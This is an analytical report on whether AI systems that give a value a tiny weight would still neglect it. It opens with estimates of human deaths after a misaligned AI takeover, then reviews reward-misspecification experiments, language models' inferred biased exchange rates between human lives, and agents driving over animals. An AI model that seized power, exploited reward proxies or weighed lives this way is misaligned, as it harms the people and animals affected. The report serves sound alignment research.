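Greenblatt roughly estimates that if misaligned AIs had taken over, there would be about an 85 per cent chance that they had at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that such a motive exists and is enough to protect people from industrial growth. He also gives perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the motive would be large, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about, which improves the odds a little.

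| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| A wish to kill or drastically change people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Overall, Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. A small motive to spare people matters much less during the takeover itself, because killing them might determine whether the AI wins, and sparing them would then risk far more than a billionth of what it wants.

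The estimates depend heavily on how likely the motive is to exist. The reader with the star example puts the chance that AIs would have even a small reason to spare people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 15, and changing nothing else, lowers the chance that such a motive exists and is enough from about 70 per cent to 12. Most of this reader's remaining hope comes from aliens, who might pay an AI to preserve humans, or whom the AI might expect to pay later.

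Yudkowsky and Soares give the most plausible story of survival they know of in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of their supplement. In it, an AI keeps records of the people it killed and eventually sells a copy to a distant alien civilization, which runs the people as digital minds for its own purposes. The AI doesn't need to care about people to do this, because it gains from the sale. Greenblatt gives more weight to trade of this kind, since even a tiny fraction of the civilizations out there might be willing to pay enough. But he admits that they may all have better uses for their resources.

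Another reader of Greenblatt's notes expects an AI takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, so an AI willing to let billions die from industrial growth would probably have to defeat the survivors too. An outcome in between would require the AI's concern for people to be strong enough to stop it from killing them during the takeover but too weak to make it protect them afterwards. If that range of concern is narrow, a slight concern is less likely to save part of humanity than Greenblatt's averages suggest.

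How much this matters depends on what people hope to keep. Soares cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe, so he sees a small human future on a spare asteroid as a minor consolation. Another commenter on his post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. For them, a weight of a billionth instead of zero could mean a long life rather than death, even though it would hardly change what happens to the galaxies.

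## Evidence from trained systems

The dispute over an AI that cares slightly about people is about systems nobody has built, so experiments on existing systems can't settle it. They can still show what happens when training uses the wrong weights, what exchange rates between values current systems seem to have, and whether those systems optimize consistently enough for a small weight to lead to a corner solution.

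### Faulty rewards in four simulators

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxies for the true rewards across four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies and measured how much true reward the agents earned.

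They sorted the proxies into misweightings and two other kinds of error. An *ontological* error means using the wrong measure for a concept, such as average speed in place of average commute time. A *scope* error means measuring too small an area, such as traffic speed only near a merge. One of the ontological errors, a COVID proxy that ignores political cost, counts as an omission in this report.

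Pan and colleagues then enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. True reward fell as the networks grew for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly, because the larger networks had learned a different behavior.

In one of these cases, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the proxy rewards average speed instead of short commutes. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised both the average speed and the average commute time.

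Average speed is a poor substitute for commute time. Suppose 20 cars travel at 10 metres per second and one of them stops. The average speed still rises if the other 19 go faster than about 10.5 metres per second. The stopped car can lower the average by only a limited amount because its speed can't fall below zero, but its driver's commute time can keep growing without limit.

### The four misweighted proxies

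Four of the nine proxies had the right goods and the wrong weights.

| Setting | Good with too little weight | Main competing goods | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Avoiding acceleration | Short commutes | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Avoiding lane changes | Short commutes | Fell suddenly |
| COVID | Public health | The economy and political cost | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | Survival and points | Did not fall |

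The Riverraid result depends on how the researchers increased the agent's capability. Using a larger network did not lower the true reward. Longer training raised both the proxy and the true reward at first, but then the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell.

The acceleration proxy may not have been harmless either. To test methods of detecting bad behaviour, one of the researchers labelled agents acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, leaving out unclear cases. For one of the misweighted traffic proxies, 7 of 10 agents were problematic, and for the other, 9 of 12 were. Both proxies therefore produced many agents that did badly compared with others, even though results worsened with network size for only one of them.

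The weight on lane changes seems to have worked until the agent became capable enough to gain a lot by ignoring it. We would expect this if, as the agent became more skilled, avoiding a lane change came to mean giving up more than its exchange rate allowed. But we can't tell whether the weight then acted like zero, because Pan and colleagues didn't train agents with that weight set to zero for comparison. They also don't report the sizes of the weights, so we can't calculate a threshold.

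In the COVID results, underweighting health did no harm, but ignoring political cost did. These results don't provide the missing comparison, because health and political cost are different goods with different opportunity costs. A fair test would have underweighted and omitted the same good.

### How researchers infer a language model's exchange rates

If a language model has an exchange rate between lives in Japan and lives in the United States, researchers have to infer it from the model's choices, because nobody writes down what it should be.

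In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

They then gave every outcome x a utility that varies randomly around an average, μ(x), with a spread of σ(x). The probability that a model prefers x to y is

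Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ turns the gap between the averages, measured against the noise, into a probability between 0 and 1. If the gap is 1 and both spreads are 1, for example, the model chooses x about 76 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best match the recorded choices.

To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that consist of N units of some good X, such as N people from a given country saved from a terminal illness. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities for each good:

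U(N) = a ln N + b

The curves usually fitted very closely, and the researchers dropped the goods whose curves didn't. Two quantities of different goods are equivalent when their curves give the same utility. If both curves have the same slope, a, the exchange rate is the same at every quantity and depends only on the difference between the two values of b.

By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life as much as about 10 American lives, and one atheist life as much as about 10 Christian lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

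### The same answers, different allocations

GPT-4o's exchange rate of 10 to 1 in favor of Japanese lives doesn't show that it would save only Japanese people if it had to divide medical help between Japan and the other country, because none of the questions included an option that saved some people from each.

Suppose a model saves J Japanese people and U Americans, and consider two ways it could score the result.

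| Score | Score for 10 Japanese | Score for 100 Americans | Best use of 1,000 rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + 10J + U) | ln 101 | ln 101 | 1,000 Japanese |
| ln(1 + 10J) + ln(1 + U) | ln 101 | ln 101 | 500 of each |

The two scores are identical whenever J or U is zero, so they predict the same answer to every question that compares some number of Japanese people with some number of Americans, and both give an exchange rate of exactly 10 to 1. But the top row adds up lives at a constant rate before applying the logarithm, so it leads to a corner solution. The bottom row has separate diminishing returns for each country, and the tenfold difference has almost no effect on the allocation. A tester would have to offer mixtures, such as 600 Japanese and 400 Americans against 500 of each, to find out which score is closer to the truth.

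The exchange rate can also change with quantity if the slopes differ. Suppose the slope is 1 for one good and 0.8 for another, and one unit of the first is worth 10 units of the second. A million units of the first are then worth about 316 million units of the second, so the rate rises from 10 to about 316. Over the small quantities in a survey, a difference in slopes could be hard to distinguish from noise.

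Choices about time show how far wrong such an extrapolation can go. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts in 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely, with a discount rate that falls as the delay grows, and an exponential curve poorly, with a rate that stays constant. Suppose that money loses half its value over 60 months on both curves. After 1,000 years, it keeps about half a per cent of its value on the hyperbolic curve, but less than one part in 10⁶⁰ on the exponential one. The experiment tested delays of only up to five years, so it is not known whether even the hyperbolic curve fits beyond that.

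### What changes with the wording

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the form of the question. They translated the question into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased it, changed the option labels and placed it after long passages of software work. The utilities stayed highly correlated. But a high correlation across varied outcomes mainly shows that a model still prefers the same kinds of outcome. The gap in utility between two nationalities could change a great deal with little effect on the correlation.

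Someone who reran the experiment with the released code found a change of this kind. The original question asked a model to compare saving one group with saving another, but didn't say what would happen to the group it didn't choose. A model might take these as two unrelated pieces of good news. The new version stated that the other group would die.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
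|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The paper's first author replied that the question was meant to compare two pieces of news, not two exclusive outcomes, so different answers were to be expected. He added that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. If the question does compare pieces of news, it is a poor basis for predicting how resources would be allocated, since allocation means giving up one outcome to get another.

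The answers offered to a model also affect the results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the main results of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. They also gave five language models survey questions about values, changing only the order of the answers or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the replies by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

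A model that is allowed to declare indifference might do so because it is indifferent or because it has learned that this is the proper thing to say. Forcing it to choose, however, can make a very slight inclination look like a firm preference.

Order effects can hide a small weight. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as how the models express indifference, and averaging over both orders improved the fit of their utilities. But suppose a model picks "A" unless the other option is better by at least one point. Averaging then produces a 50–50 split for any smaller gap. If one unit of a good is worth a millionth of a point to the model, a tester who offers fewer than a million units will conclude that the good is worth nothing to it.

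Order bias persists in later work. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates what models would pay for particular features. Swapping the order of the two alternatives gave similar estimates for its three main models, but all three still showed some order bias. In smaller models, the bias was so strong that the researchers couldn't fit their choice model.

A separate analysis applied a similar method to newer models. GPT-5's answers implied that it valued the lives of most racial groups about equally, but those of white people at about a twentieth as much. Grok 4 Fast's answers implied about equal value for people of different races and sexes. The questions were much like the earlier ones, so these rates may depend just as heavily on wording.

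### Paying to spare an animal

A better way to measure a model's weight on a value is to let the model act and make it give something up when it acts on that value. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel, swerve around it using a stated amount of fuel, or leave the pasture using a larger amount. In the main experiments, the instructions never said that anyone was counting the animals.

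These experiments used two versions of the instructions. One scored the crew on crops, teamwork and whether each driver behaved as a moral agent, without defining "moral". The other left out morality. The table shows the share of encounters in which some of the models drove over the animal.

| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
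| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The right-hand column includes something close to the earlier test with free gifts. About 22 per cent of detours required no extra fuel, so a driver with even a tiny concern for animals and no other reason to go straight would take them. GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over every animal they met, including those they could have avoided without extra fuel, so by this test their weight on animals was zero.

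When the instructions mentioned morality, Terra drove over the animal in only 3 of 712 encounters. Its training evidently left it able to recognise that animals matter, but the instructions largely determined whether this affected its choices, so it is inaccurate to say that Terra gives animals either no weight or a lot. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote in its reasoning that it might be supposed to avoid animals but that the briefing mentioned no penalty, and it drove on.

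Even in the version with morality, the results depended heavily on other details of the setup. That version included four points about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals. When Brazilek and colleagues removed them, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 drove over animals fell from 18 per cent of encounters to about 3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 39 per cent to about 4. Turning off reasoning raised Haiku 4.5's rate from 4.5 per cent to 94.3.

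The exchange rates earlier in the report were fixed, but how much of one value these models give up for another depends on irrelevant details of their instructions. A developer who finds a satisfactory weight in testing may therefore get quite a different one in use.

### Higher prices for sparing them

Brazilek and colleagues also varied the fuel needed for a detour from 1 unit to 8, with morality mentioned. An agent that always applied one exact exchange rate to all animals would swerve every time up to some amount of fuel and never above it.

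None of the models behaved like this within the tested range. Sonnet 5 drove over the animal in 17 per cent of encounters at a price of 1 and in 38.7 per cent at a price of 8, and the rate rose fairly steadily in between. Terra drove over animals more often at higher prices but still spared them about 95 per cent of the time at the highest price. GPT-5 mini showed no clear response to price.

A gradual rise could mean that Sonnet 5 chooses with some randomness, or that it has different exchange rates for different animals. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that the models may spare farm animals partly for their value as property. Each decision came from a fresh copy of the model with no memory of earlier decisions, so the copies had no common plan.

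We can't tell from these prices where Sonnet 5 would stop sparing animals. If its share continued to rise in a straight line, it would reach 100 per cent at a price of about 28. Brazilek and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent increase in price raises the share by about half a per cent, and at that rate the share would reach 100 per cent at a price of about 53. The share could also level off below 100 per cent, in which case Sonnet 5 would spare some animals at any price.

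The detours may also have sacrificed less than the displayed fuel figures suggest. Each tractor had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest while avoiding every animal, and none ever ran out, so using fuel on a detour meant losing almost no corn. Terra brought in the most corn while sparing nearly all the animals. The results show that several models respond to the fuel figures on the screen, but not how much of the harvest they would give up to spare animals.

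### Consistency and corner solutions

An agent reaches a corner solution only if it consistently chooses the higher-scoring option. If current systems make too many random mistakes, they might give something to a neglected value by accident.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' preferences were consistent by looking for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. They also tested consistency with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

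Suppose an agent divides 1,000 units of a resource between A and B, one at a time, and makes the higher-scoring choice 60 per cent of the time. If B's weight is below the threshold, B gets about 400 units, all through the agent's mistakes, whether its weight is a millionth or zero. If the agent makes more mistakes when the scores are close, B gets more with a weight just below the threshold than with a zero weight, but a tiny weight still gets it almost exactly the same amount as zero. Inconsistent choices can therefore prevent a corner solution without making a tiny weight any more effective.

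Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. They gave it the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The study's measure of *error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes show no consistent direction.

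The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. For all the advanced models in the study, error-incoherence rose as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer. But even on the same task, attempts that happened to run longer were more incoherent, with little difference in accuracy.

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

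*Utility Engineering* found that larger models were more consistent, but it measured something different from this study. Choosing between two short descriptions takes one step, while repairing software can take many. The finding about easy questions agrees with *Utility Engineering*. An agent that repeatedly decides whether to use the next unit of energy for A or B may face a long series of easy questions, so it could reach a corner solution even if it handled complicated projects erratically.

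Random errors also tend to cancel out over many decisions, while bias accumulates. Suppose variance makes up 99 per cent of the expected squared error in a single decision, the random errors are independent, and the results of the decisions add up. After 99 decisions, bias accounts for half of the squared error in the total, and after about 10,000 it accounts for 99 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduces incoherence. An agent whose individual decisions seem mostly erratic could therefore neglect a value quite reliably across a whole economy.

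This doesn't apply when decisions can't be averaged, such as when a single mistake is irreversible. It also fails if an early random error affects all later decisions. Both studies used models older than GPT-5.6 or Sonnet 5, so current systems may be more or less consistent.

### The comparison still to be made

None of these experiments compares a low weight with a zero weight on the same good as the trade-offs become more extreme. Pan and colleagues increased capability but did not include a zero-weight version of the misweighted proxies. *Utility Engineering* measured exchange rates without asking models to allocate anything. *HarvestBench* changed the price only eightfold and did not train models with different weights on animals.

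Researchers could train several agents that differ only in their reward for B, then raise the amount of A that each unit of B displaces from 1 to 10,000. The table shows the share of resources that a perfectly consistent agent would give to B.

| Reward for B | 1 A per B | 100 A per B | 10,000 A per B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant value, weight 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant value, weight 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
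| Logarithmic value for A and B, weight on B 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If 1,000 is the right weight, an agent with a weight of 10 looks perfectly aligned in the left-hand column, but in the middle column it looks as if its designers had left B out. This would be the clearest demonstration that misweighting a value can amount to omitting it. In the bottom row, by contrast, a small weight would keep its effect however extreme the trade-off became.

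Real agents would be noisier than this, and an agent that gave B 1 per cent of its resources might be doing so by mistake. The researchers would therefore need to check whether the agent with no reward for B gave it just as much. They would also need to check what the agents had learned, because an agent trained with a weight of 10 may act on a different weight or rule. Free offers of B, and offers that mix the two goods, would help with both problems.

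Writing the weights into a language model's instructions would be much easier than training the model to have them, but it would mostly test whether the model can multiply.

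## Ways of combining values that keep small weights effective

Several ways of combining values can keep a value with a low weight from getting nothing. We can compare them using the earlier boat, which holds 1,000 crates. Its cargo is worth the square root of food times water to the crew, so the best cargo has 500 crates of each and is worth 500. Suppose an AI loader gives food its correct weight of 1 but gives water a weight of 0.001 instead of 1. If the loader maximizes the weighted sum of crates, it again packs only food, and the cargo is worth nothing.

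### Curved scores

If the loader instead adds the logarithms of the two amounts, with the same weights, it packs 999 crates of food and one of water. Multiplying the two amounts, with water raised to the power 0.001, leads to the same cargo, because the logarithm of that product is the same sum. This cargo is worth about 32, or 6 per cent of the value of the best cargo. Logarithms rule out a cargo with no water, but water's share is still about as small as its weight.

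A steeper curve helps more. If doubling the amount of a good cuts its marginal value to a quarter instead of a half, the loader packs 31 crates of water, and the cargo is worth 172. With still steeper curves, the loader comes close to *maximin* (choosing the option whose lowest amount is highest) and packs almost equal amounts, whatever the weights.

This works only if the weight multiplies the value of the water. If the designer instead multiplies the number of water crates by 0.001 and then applies maximin, the loader treats water as extremely scarce and packs 999 crates of water and one crate of food.

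Strict maximin also ignores every gain except gains in the lowest amount. A *soft maximin* gives priority to whatever is scarcest but still counts other gains. One version scores x crates of a good as 1 − e^(−x/100), so each further 100 crates adds about 63 per cent less than the 100 before. The marginal values, with the weight of 0.001 on water, are equal when

food − water = 100 × ln 1,000 ≈ 691

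The loader packs 845 crates of food and 155 of water, worth about 362. The gap stays at 691 crates on a larger boat, so water's share approaches half as the boat grows, whereas with logarithms it stays at a tenth of a per cent. A boat with room for fewer than 691 crates would carry no water. If the scale in the formula were 1,000 instead of 100, the gap would be 6,908 crates, and the original boat would carry no water either. The designer therefore has to choose a suitable scale instead of the right weight.

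This curve also makes the loader almost indifferent to gains once it has plenty of both goods. Another version measures each good from a reference point, such as what the crew needs. It uses ln(1 + x) above that point and 1 − e^(−x) below it, so shortages are urgent but gains still matter. If the crew needs 300 crates of each good and x counts in tens of crates, the loader packs 269 crates of water, and the water and food together are worth about 443.

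### Curved rewards for language models

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested a curve of this kind. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and they train the language model to give answers with higher rewards. If one answer's reward is d points higher than another's, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

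Wang and colleagues replace the reward for each answer with ln p, where p is the probability that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer that is good enough. An extra point of reward adds about one point to ln p when the answer is much worse than the reference, and almost nothing when it is much better.

They combine helpfulness and harmlessness by adding the two logarithms. If the two judgements are independent, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in both respects. Suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on each value, while another has a 45 per cent chance on one and 99 per cent on the other. The original rewards add up to the same total for both answers, so training on that total favours neither. But the chance of being good in both respects is 81 per cent for the first answer and about 45 per cent for the second,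 so the curved reward favours the balanced one.

Wang and colleagues trained a small Google model with both methods and tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in the ordinary sum. Curved rewards improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more than the best ordinary sum did, according to a separate model used in place of human judges. The models trained on curved rewards for a single goal also relied less on tricks that raise reward models' scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a professional.

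These experiments don't show that the method would keep a value with a weight of 0.001 effective, because Wang and colleagues don't put weights on the logarithms. They adjust the balance between the two goals through the reference answers. A lower standard for one goal makes its curve level off sooner, which shifts training toward the other.

One more point of reward adds 1 − p to the logarithm, where p is the chance that the model's answer beats the reference. That is never more than 1, so a point of harmlessness with a weight of 0.001 is never worth more than 0.001. If gaining that point means losing a point of helpfulness, the low weight will have no effect on training until helpfulness is almost fully satisfied, when the model's answers have a 99.9 per cent chance of beating the helpfulness reference.

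Any curve that protects a neglected value will also protect a value included by mistake. If the loader's score mistakenly included the logarithm of the number of rats on board, the loader would never choose a boat without rats, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. At vast scale, even a small share for something trivial is a lot, since a thousandth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 million.

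### Floors and penalties

A *floor* guarantees a value a minimum amount regardless of its weight. If the loader has to carry at least 200 crates of water, it packs exactly 200, whether its weight on water is 0.001, 0.9 or zero. The cargo is worth 400. But the floor does nothing for water beyond the first 200 crates, and on a boat with room for a million crates, 200 would be only 0.02% of the capacity.

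Designers often enforce a floor by penalizing any shortfall. With a fixed penalty of 5 points for each missing crate, the loader packs 200 crates of water and then switches to food. A penalty of 5,000 has the same effect. Designers can therefore set a penalty much less precisely than a weight, since a weight of 5 on every crate of water would fill the boat with water. But a penalty also has a threshold, and if it is below 0.999 here, the loader packs no water.

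Another approach is to give water a temporary extra weight, called a multiplier, that adjusts during training. It rises when the loader packs less water than the floor requires and falls when it packs more. This avoids guessing a large enough penalty, but it can fail when exchange rates are constant, because the loader then packs no water while the multiplier is below 0.999 and only water while it is above. The loader could therefore meet the floor on average by filling one boat in five with water and the rest with food, which would make every cargo worthless.

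A multiplier can adjust when the trade-offs change, unlike a fixed penalty. Suppose a new drying process makes each crate of food count for 1,000 points instead of 1. A fixed penalty of 5 points for a missing crate of water is now far too low, and the loader stops packing water. A multiplier would keep rising until it reached about 1,000, but only if training continued after the discovery.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used an adjusting multiplier to make a language model as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. After each step, they updated the multiplier λ by the rule

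ln(new λ) = ln λ + αλJ

where J is how far average harm exceeds the limit and α controls the speed of adjustment.

The researchers compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. With weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, training improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the multiplier, according to GPT-4's comparisons of the answers. After three rounds of training with the multiplier, the share of harmful answers on the test questions fell from 53 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Some of that improvement may have come from new training questions that the researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers.

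Even an adjusting multiplier can stay small for a long time if it starts small, because its update rule makes small multipliers grow very slowly. Dai and colleagues started theirs at 0.5 or 1. Suppose J stays at 1 and α is 0.01, the value they used in the first round. The multiplier then takes about 100 updates to rise from 0.5 to 1, but about 100,000 to rise from 0.001 to 1. If it started at zero, it would never rise. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule to train models that work with images as well as text.

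Later work has tried to make the limit more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and proposes a method that provides one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and sets the balance between helpfulness and harm when the model writes its answers, which might let developers respond to new trade-offs without retraining.

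*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) returns to a fixed penalty. Breaking a limit can raise the reward by at most its full range, R, so with a penalty of λ per unit, the best choice can't violate the limit by more than R/λ. On the original boat, where R is about 1,000, a penalty of 100 per crate guarantees that the loader falls at most 10 crates short.

This guarantee weakens as an agent becomes able to earn larger rewards, unless the penalty grows too. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate penalty and didn't account for the reward's range, so their theorem may not cover the models they trained. Their limit also applies to average harm, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

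A floor protects a value only if the value is measured well. A loader whose measure of water doesn't exclude seawater could meet its floor with 200 crates of seawater. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's harm model often reacted to alarming words instead of meaning. For example, it rated as unsafe an answer telling a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith or wait. Part of the problem is that the harm model learns from comparisons in which one answer has to count as more harmful, even when both are harmless.

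### Uncertainty about the weights

If designers don't know the right weight, they could have the agent average over several possible weights. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post *When Goodharting is optimal* explains why this alone doesn't prevent extreme choices. In its example, a robot can move left or right. It thinks there is a 50.1 per cent chance that its task is to spend time on the left and a 49.9 per cent chance that it is to spend time on the right. Each turn on the left is worth 0.501 points on average and each turn on the right 0.499, so the robot goes left and stays there.

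The same happens on the boat. If the loader thinks the weight on water is w₁ with probability p and w₂ otherwise, its average score is

food + (pw₁ + (1 − p)w₂) × water

Averaging over the possible weights gives another weighted sum. With a 90 per cent chance that the weight is 0.001 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1, the average weight is about 0.1, and the loader packs no water. If the larger possible weight is 20 instead of 1, the average is about 2, and the loader packs only water.

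Armstrong argues that the robot's behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake. If each task is equally likely to turn out to be the more probable one, someone who cares only about time on the right would prefer an even chance of getting all the robot's time to having it waste turns moving back and forth. Armstrong thinks extreme choices worry us because we know things about our values that the robot's calculation leaves out, especially that they have diminishing returns.

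Armstrong adds diminishing returns to the robot's calculation by supposing that after n turns on one side, another turn there is worth 1/(ln n + 1) instead of 1. The robot then goes back to both sides infinitely often, as long as neither probability is zero.

But something that happens infinitely often can still be extremely rare. At nearly even odds, the robot soon has a reason to switch sides, but if it gives the right-hand task a probability of only 0.001, it first has a reason to go there after roughly 10⁴³³ turns. The boat's loader does better with logarithmic returns. If it gives a probability of 0.999 to a task that counts only food and 0.001 to one that counts only water, it packs one crate of water, just as it does with logarithms and a weight of 0.001 on water. Probability acts as a weight here, so the returns curve determines how much protection a low probability gives.

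The agent may also be unsure how fast returns diminish. A commenter on Armstrong's post worries that the possibilities in which returns diminish most slowly will dominate the average. Suppose the loader is 99 per cent sure that the right score is ln food + ln water, but gives a 1 per cent chance that only food matters and each crate of it is worth 1 point. It packs about 89 crates of water instead of 500, and it would never pack more than 99, however large the boat. A reply suggests rescaling the possible scores to prevent this, but the result then depends on the scale the designer chooses.

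Armstrong concludes that we shouldn't worry too much about extreme choices if the agent averages over possible objectives, puts them on comparable scales, accounts for diminishing returns, and includes the right objective without giving it an artificially low probability. He expects the last condition to be the hardest to ensure, because objectives that capture everything people care about may be complicated, and a learning method that favours simplicity could give them very low probabilities.

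EPFL's *A New Paradigm for Multicriteria Decision Making* describes Thomas Weber's method for handling unknown weights without averaging. For each possible set of weights, the method divides each option's score by the best option's score. It then picks the option whose lowest ratio is highest. If the weight on water could be anything from 0.001 to 1,000, the loader packs 500 crates of each, which guarantees about half the best weighted score. But the method doesn't help if the range of weights is too narrow, and with a range of 0.0005 to 0.002, the loader packs no water.

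### Limited optimization

Designers can also limit how hard an agent optimizes. A *quantilizer* starts with a set of plans, usually ones that people might carry out. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, such as the best tenth.

If the set contains every possible mixture of food and water equally often, the best tenth for our loader has between 0 and 100 crates of water, with an average of 50 crates and an average value of about 204. If the set contains only loads packed by humans, who include between 400 and 600 crates of water, the best tenth has between 400 and 420, worth about 492. A weight of zero would give the same results, so the protection doesn't come from the weight, as with the gardener who picked at random among high-scoring plans.

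A quantilizer can therefore preserve things that its designers forgot. Suppose human loaders forget to pack medicine in one load in 1,000. Even if leaving out medicine raises the score and puts all those loads in the best tenth, they make up at most 1 per cent of that tenth, so the risk rises no more than tenfold. It can still add up over repeated choices. If each boat has a 1 per cent chance of sailing without medicine, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 boats will.

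The same arithmetic limits how much good a quantilizer can do. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, an agent that picks at random from the best tenth of plans has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing it. Picking from a smaller fraction raises that chance, but also raises the risk from forgotten values by the same factor.

Developers already limit optimization in a similar way when they train language models. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so the trained model keeps many behaviors that the reward doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues saw little exploitation of flaws in the reward when models stayed close to the starting model. When they allowed larger changes, performance under the ordinary weighted sum got worse.

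### Values nobody listed

The difference between a low weight and no weight matters when designers choose among these methods. The table shows how many crates of water the loader packs when the weight on water is a thousand times too low, and when water has no weight because nobody mentioned it.

| Method | Water at a weight of 0.001 | Water if nobody mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 |
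| Logarithms | 1 | 0 |
| Soft maximin, 1 − e^(−x/100) | 155 | 0 |
| Floor of 200 crates | 200 | 0 |
| Best tenth of all mixtures | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| Best tenth of human loads | 410 on average | 410 on average |

Designers can protect an underweighted value without knowing the right weight, because they already have some measure of the value and can change its curve or set a floor. If they have left a value out, they have to discover it before they can use either method. Averaging over possible objectives helps only if at least one of them includes the missing value.

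Designers might respond by listing everything that could matter and giving the doubtful items low weights. With logarithms and full weights on food and water, adding 100 doubtful goods at a weight of 0.001 each would use about 5 per cent of the boat. If one of them was medicine, the crew would get half a crate of it. This seems a reasonable use of space if most of the items are harmless, but a long list is also more likely to include something harmful like the rats.

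Limits on change can protect values that aren't on any list, but it matters whether they apply to the total or to each kind of thing. Suppose the boat arrives with 500 crates of food, 480 of water and 20 of medicine, and the loader may replace up to 50 crates with food. If medicine isn't in its score and water has a weight of 0.001, it removes all the medicine first. A rule against reducing any kind of cargo by more than a tenth would leave 18 crates of medicine, as long as the loader could tell medicine apart from other cargo. The same rule would also protect unwanted things, such as rats, by keeping at least nine tenths of them on board.
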